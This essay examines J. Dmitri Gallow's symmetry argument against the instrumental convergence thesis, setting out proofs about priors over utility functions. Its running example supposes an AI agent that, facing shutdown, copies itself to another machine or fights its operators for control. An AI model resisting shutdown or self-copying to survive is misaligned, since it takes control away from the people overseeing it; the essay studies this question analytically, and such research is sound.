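# Is self-preservation more likely to be optimal when an agent's utility function is drawn from a symmetric prior?

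## What does the symmetry argument say, and what does it oppose?

According to the symmetry argument in decision theory, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to prefer survival. For every set of goals on which a plan of survival beats a rival plan, there is another set on which the rival wins by the same margin, and the observer has no reason to think one set more likely than the other. The argument opposes a well-known view about artificial intelligence, that an agent with unknown goals would probably try to stay in existence because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that is still around to work on it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proved a version of the argument in a 2023 draft, and *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2024.

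Suppose an agent runs a pumping station, and its operators announce that they will switch the agent off tonight. The agent can comply, in which case the station will certainly stand idle. Or it can copy itself to another machine and carry on, in which case there is a 70% chance that the station keeps pumping and a 30% chance that it floods. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how well each result satisfies the agent's goals, idle scores 2, pumping 9 and flooded 4. Survival scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 on average and compliance scores 2, so the agent prefers survival by 5.5.

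But those numbers are invented, and we could have chosen others. If we reverse the scale by replacing each number with 10 minus itself, idle gets 8, pumping 1 and flooded 6. Survival now averages 2.5 and compliance scores 8, so the margin is again 5.5, but in favour of compliance. These would be strange goals for a pump operator, but someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't count that as evidence against them.

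### The terms of the argument

The numbers in the example make up a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent's goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* calls it a desire function. An *outcome* is anything the function gives a number to. The outcomes in the example are three rough descriptions of a pumping station, while those in Gallow's model are complete ways the world might be, which he calls worlds. An outcome in which the agent no longer exists also gets a number, as the idle station did.

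A plan seldom settles which outcome will come about. It produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. Compliance gives the idle station probability 1, and survival splits its probability 70 to 30 between pumping and flooding. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(w) × U(w)

Here U(w) is the utility of outcome w, P_A(w) is the probability of w given plan A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent is rational only in the sense that it prefers the plan with the higher expected utility, whatever its goals are. An *optimal plan* has at least as much expected utility as every other available plan.

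A *plan* fully specifies what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. "Copy yourself to another machine" is only the start of a plan, which must also cover what the agent does if, for example, the copying fails or the operators notice. In what decision theorists call resolute choice, the agent picks the best whole plan at the outset and then sticks to it. A sophisticated chooser instead makes its decisions one at a time and allows for the possibility that its later self will not do what it now intends. Gallow's result applies to whole plans when the agent chooses resolutely.

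The remaining term is the *prior over utility functions*, the observer's probability distribution over what the agent's utility function might be. It represents the observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants, even though the agent itself may be certain, whereas the lottery represents the agent's uncertainty about what will happen if it follows a plan.

Suppose we set each outcome's utility by rolling a separate die. The mean is 3.5, and a 6 is as likely as a 1, a 5 as likely as a 2, and a 4 as likely as a 3. If we replace every 6 in a utility function with a 1, every 5 with a 2, every 4 with a 3, and vice versa, the new utility function is exactly as likely as the old one. A prior with this property is *symmetric about the mean*. Gallow assumes something similar for utilities that can be any real number. For the observer, every outcome has the same expected utility, probability is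 distributed symmetrically around that value, and knowing the utilities of some outcomes doesn't help predict the others. When a prior meets these conditions, he describes the agent's desires as "sampled randomly".

### The thesis of instrumental convergence

The symmetry argument opposes a view that goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to protect themselves from harm. By a drive he meant a tendency that is "present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could remove it. His favourite illustration is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot that aims to play good chess can't play once it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent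 that. The robot doesn't need to fear death, because its reason to survive comes entirely from its goal of playing good chess.

Most people now discuss the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they are useful means to a wide range of final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's cognition, better technology and more resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses nearly the same wording, but describes the agents as "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

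Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason now to make sure it will still be around then, because in many scenarios it could act to raise the probability of achieving the goal. Agents that place no value on their own survival would still care about it, but only "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He weakens the claim further for software. A program that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular one, and the continuation of its goals then becomes a large part of what survival means. In that sense, the copy in the pumping example counts as the agent's survival.

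Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), whose *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* offers mathematical models in support of Omohundro and Bostrom, compare predicting self-preservation to predicting the winner of a chess game. Someone who plays against a vastly stronger program cannot foresee its next move but can foresee who will win. Similarly, they argue, it may be impossible to guess a very capable agent's detailed plan and yet safe to predict that the agent will preserve itself. They also state a condition that people tend to omit when they summarize the claim. A machine that wants paperclips has an incentive to preserve itself provided it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it.

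### Orthogonality and the random draw

Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with a second one, that intelligence and final goals are *orthogonal*, meaning that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. For example, a superintelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom intended the thesis to discourage people from assuming that machines have human motives.

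Some of an agent's reasons for action can be predicted even if, as orthogonality implies, the agent could want anything. Sharadin shows this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* by imagining a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent has a reason to press the button, whatever its goals. Bostrom in effect proposes that survival and resources are close to being such buttons, so an observer can predict some of what an agent will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

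Gallow starts from the same premise but argues in the other direction. If we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, then checking a few familiar goals and finding that they all favour survival proves very little, because humans chose them. He argues that the fair procedure is to treat the agent's utility function as a random draw from the space of all possible ones and work out what follows.

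This goes further than orthogonality, which is a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and assigns no probabilities to them. Bostrom notes that orthogonality does not make every goal easy to build into a machine in practice, and he thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than a human-like set of values. Gallow mentions the worry that an agent trained for a particular task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things. He calls the worry fair but sets it aside. He asks whether Bostrom's thesis follows if we grant that an agent's goals are a random draw.

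### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Bostrom claims that the usefulness of certain things implies that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow separates this into two theses. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful to an agent. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it will probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. For survival, the first claim is that being around later would help the agent, and the second is that trying to be around later is rational.

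He grants that the claim about usefulness is plausible for some of the items, but the claim about pursuit does not follow from it. He uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take and he would probably fail anyway. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what resources it takes, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing.

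The same gap exists for survival. Suppose the pumping agent wants only for the town to stay dry through one storm. If it complies with the shutdown and the operators take over, the chance of a dry town is 90%. If it could keep running without a fight, the chance would be 95%, so survival would be useful to it. But if it can keep running only by fighting the operators for control of the gates, and the fight lowers the chance to 80%, the agent does best by letting them switch it off. This holds even though its goal is ordinary and it places no value on its own destruction.

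Gallow thinks that informal discussions of an AI system's "incentives" overlook this difference. Saying that an agent has an incentive to survive can mean that survival would be useful to it or that pursuing survival is rational for it. The first is easier to establish, but a forecast of the agent's behaviour requires the second. Some people have objected that the costs of acquiring resources or technology would be much lower for a superintelligent agent, so the difference would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about its desires. That seems right about costs in this sense, but it does not apply to the risk of failure, which Gallow lists separately and which could shrink as an agent becomes more capable, whatever the agent wants.

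### The argument applied to survival

The published paper proves its result for any two acts. Gallow gave the version that mentions self-preservation by name on a discussion forum, where he had invited comments on the 2023 draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*. One reader asked whether an agent whose final goal is suicide was just a single exception, with every other goal still favouring self-preservation. Gallow replied that infinitely many goals do not, and then generalised: "take any self-preservation contingency plan, A, and any other contingency plan, B". He said that an observer who starts out uncertain about what the agent wants should think its desires just as likely to make A more rational than B as to make B more rational than A. He described this as rough and subject to a number of caveats.

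The reader also asked whether an agent that wants to preserve its goals must preserve itself, since an agent that perishes loses its goals. Gallow replied that his utility functions range over worlds, each of which includes all of history and every region of space. A world can satisfy an agent's desires to a high or low degree even if the agent dies early in it or never exists in it. People can want to die or want never to have been born, and Gallow assumes that artificial agents can in principle have such desires too.

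Under the heading of symmetry it is possible to assert at least three different things about survival plans and their rivals:

1. *Existence.* For any survival plan and any rival that produces a different lottery, some utility function favours the rival.
2. *Pairwise equality.* For any survival plan and any rival, the agent is as likely to prefer the rival as to prefer the survival plan.
3. *No survival bias.* The agent's optimal plan is no more likely to be one in which it survives than one in which it does not.

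The claim that some utility functions give an agent no reason to preserve itself requires no prior, since it is only about which utility functions are possible. It is also compatible with everything Bostrom wrote. Gallow calls his own results of this kind warm-up exercises that do not count against a thesis about likelihood. Sharadin similarly notes that one possible goal without the convergent reason does not refute a claim about a wide range of goals.

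Pairwise equality is a claim about probability, so it depends on the prior, and it compares two fully specified plans at a time. Gallow asserts it in his forum reply and proves it for random desires using the prior's symmetry. The claim of no survival bias concerns which of all the available plans is best, and this is the claim that would contradict the instrumental convergence thesis as applied to survival. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in his paper, where he argues that if an agent's desires are drawn at random, an observer should not think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival.

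If the agent has only two possible plans, one in which it survives and one in which it does not, then pairwise equality and the absence of survival bias are equivalent. With more than two plans, they are separate questions. One critic in the forum discussion accepted pairwise equality but argued that it does not affect the convergence thesis, because that thesis is about whole groups of plans, or "large classes of possible strategies", as Benson-Tilsen and Soares put it.

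## Is a rival plan always as likely to be preferred?

The existence claim is the easiest of these to prove. Gallow starts with hand-picked goals. For example, if an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or developing new technology would just delay the milk. His Proposition 1 then generalises this by showing that if two plans produce different lotteries, infinitely many utility functions favour the first plan and infinitely many favour the second.

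The proof takes a few lines. If the lotteries of plans A and B differ, some set of outcomes X has a higher probability under A than under B. Give every outcome in X the utility x, and every other outcome some lower utility y. The difference in expected utility is then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) × (P_A(X) − P_B(X))

Both factors are positive, so the agent prefers A, and there are infinitely many ways to choose x and y. An agent that assigns the higher number to the outcomes outside X prefers B instead, because those outcomes are more probable under B. In the pumping example, compliance always leads to the idle station and survival never does, so any agent that likes the idle station best and is indifferent between the other two outcomes prefers compliance.

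Each side contains infinitely many utility functions, but one side can still take up more of the space than the other, even if their members can be matched one for one. For example, we can pair every point in the first ten centimetres of a metre rule with exactly one point in the other ninety, by matching the point at x centimetres with the point at 10 + 9x. But a speck of dust that is equally likely to land anywhere on the rule has a 90% chance of landing in the longer part.

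Another drawback of counting utility functions is that multiplying one by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the agent's preferences among lotteries unchanged. The functions in Gallow's proof differ only in this way, because the agent ranks lotteries by how probable they make X, whatever x and y are. So the proof's infinitely many functions represent a single set of preferences. To compare the two sides, the observer needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each region of the space of utility functions.

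### Gallow's conditions on the prior

Gallow assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, w_1 to w_N. The observer doesn't know their utilities and treats them as random variables, U_1 to U_N. When Gallow describes desires as "sampled randomly", he means that these variables meet four conditions:

1. Each U_k has a continuous distribution with a density q_k, so no single value has a positive probability.
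2. All the U_k have the same mean, m.
3. Each density is symmetric about that mean: q_k(m + x) = q_k(m − x) for every x.
4. The U_k are mutually independent, so an observer who learns the utilities of some outcomes learns nothing about the others.

The dice from the earlier example fail only the first condition. One reader of the draft suspected that no distribution could satisfy all of the conditions if the possible worlds and desires are unbounded. For a finite number of worlds, at least, we can satisfy them all by drawing each utility independently from the same normal distribution. The conditions don't require every real number to be equally likely as a utility, which would be impossible.

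The conditions also allow outcomes to have different distributions. The observer might expect the agent to be nearly indifferent to one outcome and to feel strongly about another, without knowing whether the agent likes or dislikes it. Normal distributions with equal means meet all four conditions even if the standard deviation is 1 for the first outcome and 100 for the second.

### Proposition 3 and its proof

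According to Gallow's Proposition 3, pairwise equality holds for any two plans A and B whenever the prior meets these conditions.

The proposition holds whatever the plans do. One reader complained that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling self-preservation or acquiring resources, and Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every model rather than about a particular one. The proposition also holds whether or not A and B can lead to the same outcome. It holds under both evidential decision theory, which defines P_A as the agent's probabilities conditional on its choosing A, and causal decision theory, which defines P_A as the probabilities of what would result if the agent chose A. Under both definitions, P_A is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the proof uses nothing else about it.

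Gallow begins his proof by measuring every utility from the mean, so that V_k = U_k − m. This lowers the expected utility of both plans by m and leaves the comparison between them unchanged. The margin by which the agent prefers A is then

Z = Σ c_k × V_k, where c_k = P_A(w_k) − P_B(w_k)

The agent prefers A if Z is positive and B if Z is negative. Each c_k is a fixed number, the probability of outcome k under A minus its probability under B. Only the V_k are random, and each is symmetric about zero. We need to show that their weighted sum, Z, is also symmetric about zero.

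Gallow does this with *characteristic functions*. The characteristic function of a random variable V is the expected value of e^(itV), where i is the square root of −1 and t is any real number. Two variables with the same characteristic function have the same distribution. Since e^(itV) = cos(tV) + i sin(tV), the function's real part is the expected value of cos(tV) and its imaginary part is the expected value of sin(tV). If V is symmetric about zero, the imaginary part is zero, because sin(−tV) = −sin(tV) and so positive and negative values of V cancel. The converse also holds, because replacing V with −V changes only the sign of the imaginary part. If that part is zero for every t, V and −V have the same characteristic function and therefore the same distribution.

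A variable is thus symmetric about zero exactly when its characteristic function is real. Write φ_k for the characteristic function of V_k. Because the V_k are independent, the characteristic function of their weighted sum is a product:

φ_Z(t) = φ_1(c_1 t) × φ_2(c_2 t) × … × φ_N(c_N t)

The characteristic function of Z, the difference between the two plans' expected utilities, is a product of real factors, so it is real. Z is therefore symmetric about zero and as likely to be positive as negative. If the two lotteries differ, ties have probability zero because the utilities are continuous and independent, so the agent has exactly a 50% chance of preferring each plan.

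### A proof by reflection

There is a more elementary way to reach the same result. Take any utility function U and reflect it about the mean, so that every outcome w gets the utility

U′(w) = 2m − U(w)

An outcome that was 3 above the mean is now 3 below it. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the expected utility of any plan changes from EU(A) to 2m − EU(A). When we subtract one plan's new expected utility from another's, the 2m cancels:

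(2m − EU(A)) − (2m − EU(B)) = −(EU(A) − EU(B))

Reflecting a utility function reverses the sign of the margin between plans A and B but keeps its size. So each utility function that favours A has a partner that favours B by the same amount, and reflecting the partner gives back the original function. If the prior gives every set of utility functions the same probability as the set of their reflections, A is as likely to be preferred to B as B is to A.

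Suppose the result of compliance in the pumping station example is now less predictable, with a 60% chance that the station stands idle, a 30% chance that the operators get it pumping and a 10% chance that it floods. Survival still gives a 70% chance of pumping and a 30% chance of flooding. We roll a die for each outcome's utility, so m is 3.5 and reflection replaces each utility u with 7 − u.

| | Idle | Pumping | Flooded | EU of survival | EU of compliance | Margin for survival |
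|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | +1.8 |
| Reflected utilities | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.7 | −1.8 |

Three dice can fall in 216 ways, so we can check the whole prior by counting. Survival and compliance tie in 12 of the 216 utility functions, and the agent prefers each plan in half of the remaining 204, or 102. The ties arise because a die has only six values, and they make the agent's chance of preferring each plan about 47% here instead of 50%.

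### Independence is not necessary

The reflection proof does not need independence, which Gallow uses to multiply the characteristic functions. This matters because several readers of the draft objected specifically to that condition. They argued that if two worlds share most of their features, an agent that likes one will probably like the other. Suppose two worlds contain the same working pumping station and differ only in the colour of its door. An observer who learned that the agent gives the first world a very high utility would expect it to give the second a high utility too.

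One of the readers thought that a Gaussian process would be a more realistic prior. The textbook chapter *Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression* defines this as a process in which any finite collection of values has a multivariate normal distribution, described completely by its means and covariances. The observer can use the covariances to give similar worlds strongly correlated utilities.

Suppose the observer adopts such a prior and gives every world the same mean, m. Reflecting the utilities about m leaves their means unchanged. It also leaves the covariance of any two utilities unchanged, because it flips the sign of both deviations from m and so preserves their product. The means and covariances fix the distribution, so the reflected prior is identical to the original. Pairwise equality therefore holds however strongly the utilities are correlated.

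Correlation does change the size of the margins. If the utilities of the two worlds with different doors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.41. With a correlation of 0.99, it falls to about 0.14. The agent will probably care about a tenth as much about the colour of the door, but the observer still has no idea which colour it prefers. So the readers were right that independence is implausible, but this does not damage Gallow's conclusion about pairs of plans. (Correlation can matter a good deal when we compare whole groups of plans.)

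### What the prior has to satisfy

What we can't do is drop independence and keep only the requirement that each outcome's utility is symmetric when taken by itself. Suppose there are just three utility functions the agent might have, all equally likely. The first gives the idle station 2 and the pumping station 1, the second gives them 3 and 2, and the third gives them 1 and 3. Each outcome is equally likely to get 1, 2 or 3, which is symmetric about a mean of 2. Yet the agent prefers the idle station in two cases out of three. The trouble is that the partners are missing: reflecting the first function about 2 gives the idle station 2 and the pumping station 3, and this prior does not include that function. (We could add a little random noise to each number so that the distributions are continuous, and the result would be the same.)

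The reflection proof requires the prior as a whole to be symmetric. If we treat a utility function as a point in a space with one dimension per outcome, the prior must have what statisticians call *central symmetry* about the point whose coordinates all equal m. This means that the displacement from that point has the same distribution as its negative. *Central subspace data depth* (2026) lists central symmetry among five notions of symmetry for distributions in several dimensions. Spherical and elliptical symmetry are stricter, while angular and halfspace symmetry are more general.

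Central symmetry is slightly more than pairwise equality requires. Suppose we start with a prior that is symmetric about the mean, take every utility function that favours survival over compliance, and multiply its distance from the mean by ten. The agent's preferences among lotteries do not change, so for any two plans, it is still as likely to prefer one as the other. But the prior is no longer centrally symmetric. A utility function that favoured survival by 1.8 now favours it by 18, while its counterpart still favours compliance by only 1.8.

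*Angular symmetry* survives this treatment, because it requires only that directions from the centre be as likely as their opposites, whatever the distances. *Data depth and floating body* (2018) records that central symmetry implies angular symmetry, which implies halfspace symmetry. The half-space depth of a point is the smallest probability on either side of any straight cut through it. According to a theorem in *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth* (2012), a point in a continuous distribution has a depth of exactly one half if and only if the distribution is angularly symmetric about that point.

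Any two plans A and B with different lotteries cut the space of utility functions in two, with those that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other. Pairwise equality for every pair of lotteries means that every such cut divides the probability in half. Adding the same constant to every utility does not change what the agent prefers, so we can first subtract from each utility function its average over the outcomes. This leaves a vector whose direction gives the agent's preference ordering over lotteries and whose length only sets the scale. Applied to these vectors, the theorem shows that, for continuous priors, pairwise equality holds for all lotteries if and only if any set of preference orderings is as likely as the set of their exact reversals.

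The condition is easier to judge in this form than in terms of densities. An observer who accepts pairwise equality in every case must think that agents who want the town dry above all else are no more likely than agents with exactly the reverse preferences.

### Priors under which pairwise equality fails

Gallow told a sceptical reader that his assumptions about rationality are just standard expected utility theory, and that objections should target how he distributes probability over desires. Even an ordinary prior can break pairwise equality.

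A prior that gives two outcomes different mean utilities is not symmetric between them, so the agent may be more likely to prefer one. Suppose the utilities of the pumping station and the idle station are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the pumping station's mean is one point higher. The agent then prefers the pumping station with a probability of about 76%. Anyone who thinks agents' goals are better satisfied on average when the agents survive is proposing a prior of this kind.

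Equal means are not sufficient either. With equal means, the observer's expectation of every plan's expected utility is m, so the margin between two plans averages zero. But one plan may usually win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot, in which case the agent is more likely to prefer it.

This happens with the exponential distribution, under which low utilities are common and high ones are rare. Suppose each outcome's utility is independent and exponential with mean 1. Compare a certain outcome, with utility U_1, to a fifty-fifty lottery over two other outcomes, with expected utility (U_2 + U_3)/2. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds a positive number s with probability e^(−s). So once U_2 and U_3 are given, the certain outcome wins with probability e^(−U_2/2) × e^(−U_3/2). The expected value of each factor is the integral of e^(−u/2) × e^(−u) from zero to infinity, which is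 2/3. The factors are independent, so we can multiply their expected values:

P(the agent prefers the certain outcome) = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

The agent prefers the lottery with probability 5/9. The certain outcome's utility is a single draw, with a median of 0.69, while the lottery's expected utility is the average of two draws, with a median of 0.84. The agent prefers the certain outcome less often but by a larger margin, 1 on average compared with 0.8 for the lottery, which offsets the difference in frequency.

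The gap widens as the lottery covers more outcomes. The agent prefers the certain outcome to a lottery with equal chances of three others 42% of the time, and this figure falls towards 37% as the number of outcomes in the lottery grows. In the original pumping example, where compliance leads to the idle station for certain and survival splits its probability 70 to 30, the agent prefers survival with a probability of about 55%. This preference depends on the shape of the distribution, not on survival as such. If we reverse the distribution, so that most outcomes are fairly good and a few are terrible, the agent prefers compliance with a probability of about 55%.

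A more extreme case is an agent that gives one of N outcomes a utility of 1 and all the others 0, where the observer thinks each outcome is equally likely to be the valued one. If this agent again chooses between a certain outcome and a fifty-fifty lottery over two others, it prefers the certain outcome with probability 1/N, because it must value that outcome. It prefers the lottery with probability 2/N, and otherwise it is indifferent. So it prefers the lottery twice as often, but by a margin of only 1/2, compared with 1 when it prefers the certain outcome. In general, such an agent prefers whichever plan makes its valued outcome more probable, however slight the difference. In the original pumping example, it prefers compliance only if it values an idle station, so it is twice as likely to prefer survival.

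The usual examples of machines with narrow goals, such as making paperclips or counting grains of sand, seem closer to these lopsided priors than to a symmetric one, because a few outcomes are very good and nearly all the rest are about equally worthless. But an agent could also be averse to exactly one outcome and indifferent among the rest. Such agents would prefer the certain outcome to the lottery twice as often as the reverse. For goals this simple, assuming a symmetric prior means assuming that an agent is as likely to have a single aversion as a single desire. Pairwise equality returns under that assumption.

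Both the exponential prior and the single-goal prior are *permutation-invariant*, which means that they do not change if we swap utilities among outcomes. This is one natural way to express the idea that we have no reason to expect the agent to favour any outcome over any other. Under such a prior, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two certain outcomes, because swapping their utilities turns every function that favours the first into an equally likely function that favours the second. But no rearrangement of outcomes can turn a certainty into a fifty-fifty lottery, so permutation invariance alone doesn't guarantee that the agent is as likely to prefer a plan with one sure result as a plan with several possible ones.

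## Is each plan then equally likely to be the best?

If the agent has more than two plans, the optimal one must beat all of its rivals under the same utility function. We can't work out how often a plan does this just from knowing that it has even odds against each rival.

Suppose there are three plans. Across the agent's possible goals, the expected utilities of the first two are independent of each other and follow the same continuous distribution, symmetric about its mean m. The third is a steady plan, whose expected utility is m whatever the agent wants. Each plan then has a 50% chance of beating each of the others. But the steady plan is optimal only when both of the others fall below m, which happens 25% of the time. The other two split the remaining 75% equally, so each is optimal 37.5% of the time.

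A prior that is symmetric about the mean makes each plan as likely to be the best as the worst, but it doesn't make different plans equally likely to be the best. Reflecting a utility function about the mean reverses the margin between every pair of plans, which reverses the agent's ranking. The best plan becomes the worst, and in a ranking of three the second-best plan stays second. The steady plan is best 25% of the time, worst 25% and in the middle 50%. Each of its rivals is best 37.5% of the time, worst 37.5% and in the middle 25%.

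If ties have probability zero, the symmetry gives each plan a 50% chance of beating any given rival. An optimal plan must beat every rival, so no plan can have more than a 50% chance of being optimal.

The same effect appears in school test results. *Leading the field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2019) starts from the observation that the schools with the highest average scores are often among the smallest. A small school's average varies more because it includes fewer pupils. If all the pupils come from the same population and their scores are normally distributed, a small school is equally likely to average above or below any one larger school. But among three or more schools of different sizes, the smallest is the most likely to have the highest average and the most likely to have the lowest. A plan's expected utility is also an average, so a plan with few possible outcomes is like a small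 school.

### Plans that share outcomes

A plan's chance of being optimal also depends on whether other plans can lead to the same outcomes. Adapting terms from the statistician Leonard Savage, Gallow calls a decision *small-world* if some outcome could result from two different plans, and *grand-world* if none could. In a grand-world decision, each outcome includes enough detail to show which plan the agent followed, so the agent can also have preferences about which plan it follows.

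Gallow's example of a small-world decision contains one certain plan for each outcome, which the agent knows would bring that outcome about, and one uncertain plan that might bring about any of them. The expected utility of the uncertain plan is an average of the utilities of all the outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The uncertain plan is therefore never uniquely optimal, and unless the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, it is worse than a certain plan that leads to an outcome the agent likes best.

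If there are three outcomes and their utilities are independent draws from the same symmetric continuous distribution, the uncertain plan still beats each certain plan half the time. But each certain plan is optimal a third of the time, and the uncertain plan is never optimal. It is never the worst plan either, because its expected utility is an average, which lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it.

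In a grand-world decision, every plan has some chance of being the best. According to Gallow's Proposition 2, each available plan is uniquely optimal for infinitely many utility functions. To construct one for plan A, we give utility x to every outcome that could result from A and a lower utility y to every other outcome. A then has expected utility x, and every other plan has expected utility y because it can't lead to any of A's outcomes. The construction fails for the uncertain plan in the small-world example because that plan can lead to every outcome, so every outcome would get x and all the plans would tie. In a grand-world version of the example, the agent might choose the uncertain plan because it would rather not know what the future holds.

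Many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, use small-world decisions. Gallow thinks Bostrom's argument should be tested on grand-world decisions, because those are the ones real agents face. For example, an agent that wants above all to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop calculating to deal with humanity. A model whose outcomes leave out what the agent does excludes this preference.

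### Plans that leave less to chance

To work out how often each plan is optimal, Gallow strengthens his assumptions about the prior. He now draws the utility of every outcome independently from the same normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected utility of plan A is a weighted sum of these utilities. If we multiply a random variable by p, we multiply its variance by p², and the variances of independent variables add up. So the variance of EU(A) is s² × Σ P_A(w)², and its standard deviation is

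SD of EU(A) = s × √(Σ P_A(w)²)

The square root equals 1 for a plan with a certain outcome. It is about 0.76 for a plan with a 70–30 split between two outcomes, 0.71 for a fifty-fifty split, 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes and 0.1 for a hundred. Gallow uses the root to measure how much a plan leaves to chance, and a smaller root means that more is left to chance. If we treat a plan's probabilities as the coordinates of a point, the root is the point's distance from the origin. Plans with a certain outcome are the furthest away, and the plan that gives every outcome the same probability is the nearest.

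In a grand-world decision the expected utilities of the plans are independent, because no two plans share an outcome. They are all normal with mean m, and they differ only in how widely they vary. According to Gallow's Proposition 4, the less a plan leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be optimal, if everything else stays the same. He illustrates this with three plans that are optimal about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. (Standard deviations in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 produce these figures.)

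There is a gap in his proof. Write σ_1 to σ_n for the standard deviations of the plans' expected utilities, φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative distribution function. Then

P(plan 1 is optimal) = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x σ_1/σ_2) × … × Φ(x σ_1/σ_n) dx

where x is the number of standard deviations by which plan 1's expected utility exceeds m, and each Φ is the probability that one of the rivals does worse. Gallow argues that every Φ grows as σ_1 grows. This is true when x is positive. But when x is negative, a larger σ_1 puts plan 1 further below the mean, and every Φ shrinks. With two plans, the gains and losses cancel exactly and the probability stays at 50%, as pairwise equality requires. So Proposition 4 is false for two plans.

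With three or more plans, the gains outweigh the losses. A change in plan 1's chance of beating one rival matters only if plan 1 beats all the others. It is much more likely to do that when its expected utility is above the mean than when it is below, so it gains more from going further above the mean than it loses from going further below. Evans and colleagues give a sound proof along these lines and note that it works for other symmetric distributions with a density, as long as the expected utilities differ only in scale.

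They also derive an exact formula for three plans:

P(plan 1 is optimal) = arccos(−σ_1² / √((σ_1² + σ_2²)(σ_1² + σ_3²))) / 2π

Suppose the pumping agent has three plans. It can stop the pumps and then let the operators switch it off, or let them switch it off with the pumps running. Each of these plans has one certain outcome. It can also copy itself to another machine, which has four equally likely outcomes, none of which the other plans could produce. If s is 1, the standard deviations of the three plans' expected utilities are 1, 1 and 0.5. The formula then gives the copying plan a probability of arccos(−0.2)/2π, or about 28.2%, of being the best.

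| Plan | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown with the pumps stopped | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Shutdown with the pumps running | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Survival | 28.2% | 43.6% | 28.2% |

Each plan still has a 50% chance of beating any other plan. Survival is less likely to be optimal here only because it has more possible outcomes, and swapping the lotteries reverses the result. If survival had one certain outcome and each shutdown plan had four equally likely ones, survival would be optimal 39.8% of the time and each shutdown plan 30.1%.

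### How large the bias can be

According to Gallow's Proposition 5, if a grand-world decision has n plans, each is optimal with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), however much it leaves to chance. This minimum is 25% for three plans and 12.5% for four. The utilities don't have to be normally distributed. They only have to meet the four conditions under which Gallow proved pairwise equality.

To be optimal, plan A must beat n − 1 rivals, and it has a 50% chance against each. If these contests were independent, like coin tosses, A would win them all with probability 1/2^(n−1). But if A beats one rival, its expected utility is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the next. So the true probability is at least 1/2^(n−1).

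A plan that leaves almost everything to chance comes close to this minimum. Its expected utility averages a huge number of independent utilities, so it is nearly always close to m, like that of the steady plan. The plan is optimal only if every rival's expected utility is below m. Against two rivals whose outcomes are certain, a plan with two equally likely outcomes is optimal 30.4% of the time. This falls to 26.4% with ten outcomes and 25.2% with a hundred. Against three such rivals, the plan with a hundred outcomes is optimal 12.7% of the time.

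Gallow stresses that an agent can be biased towards a plan and still be unlikely to choose it. He counts an agent as biased towards a plan if it chooses that plan with a probability above 1/n. He compares this to someone picking a number between one and a billion, who is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to choose either.

This is fair if all the plans leave similar amounts to chance. But in his model the bias can be much larger. Suppose one plan has a certain outcome and a hundred rivals each have a million equally likely outcomes. The rivals' expected utilities all lie very close to m, so the certain plan is optimal almost half the time, even though 1/n is about 1%.

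### Where independence matters

Propositions 4 and 5, unlike pairwise equality, can fail if the utilities of similar outcomes are strongly correlated. We can see this by turning the small-world example with three outcomes into a grand-world one. We record in each outcome whether one of the certain plans or the uncertain plan led to it, which gives six outcomes in three pairs. The uncertain plan gives each of its three outcomes the same probability. If all six utilities are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, the uncertain plan is optimal 18.5% of the time, above the 12.5% minimum for four plans.

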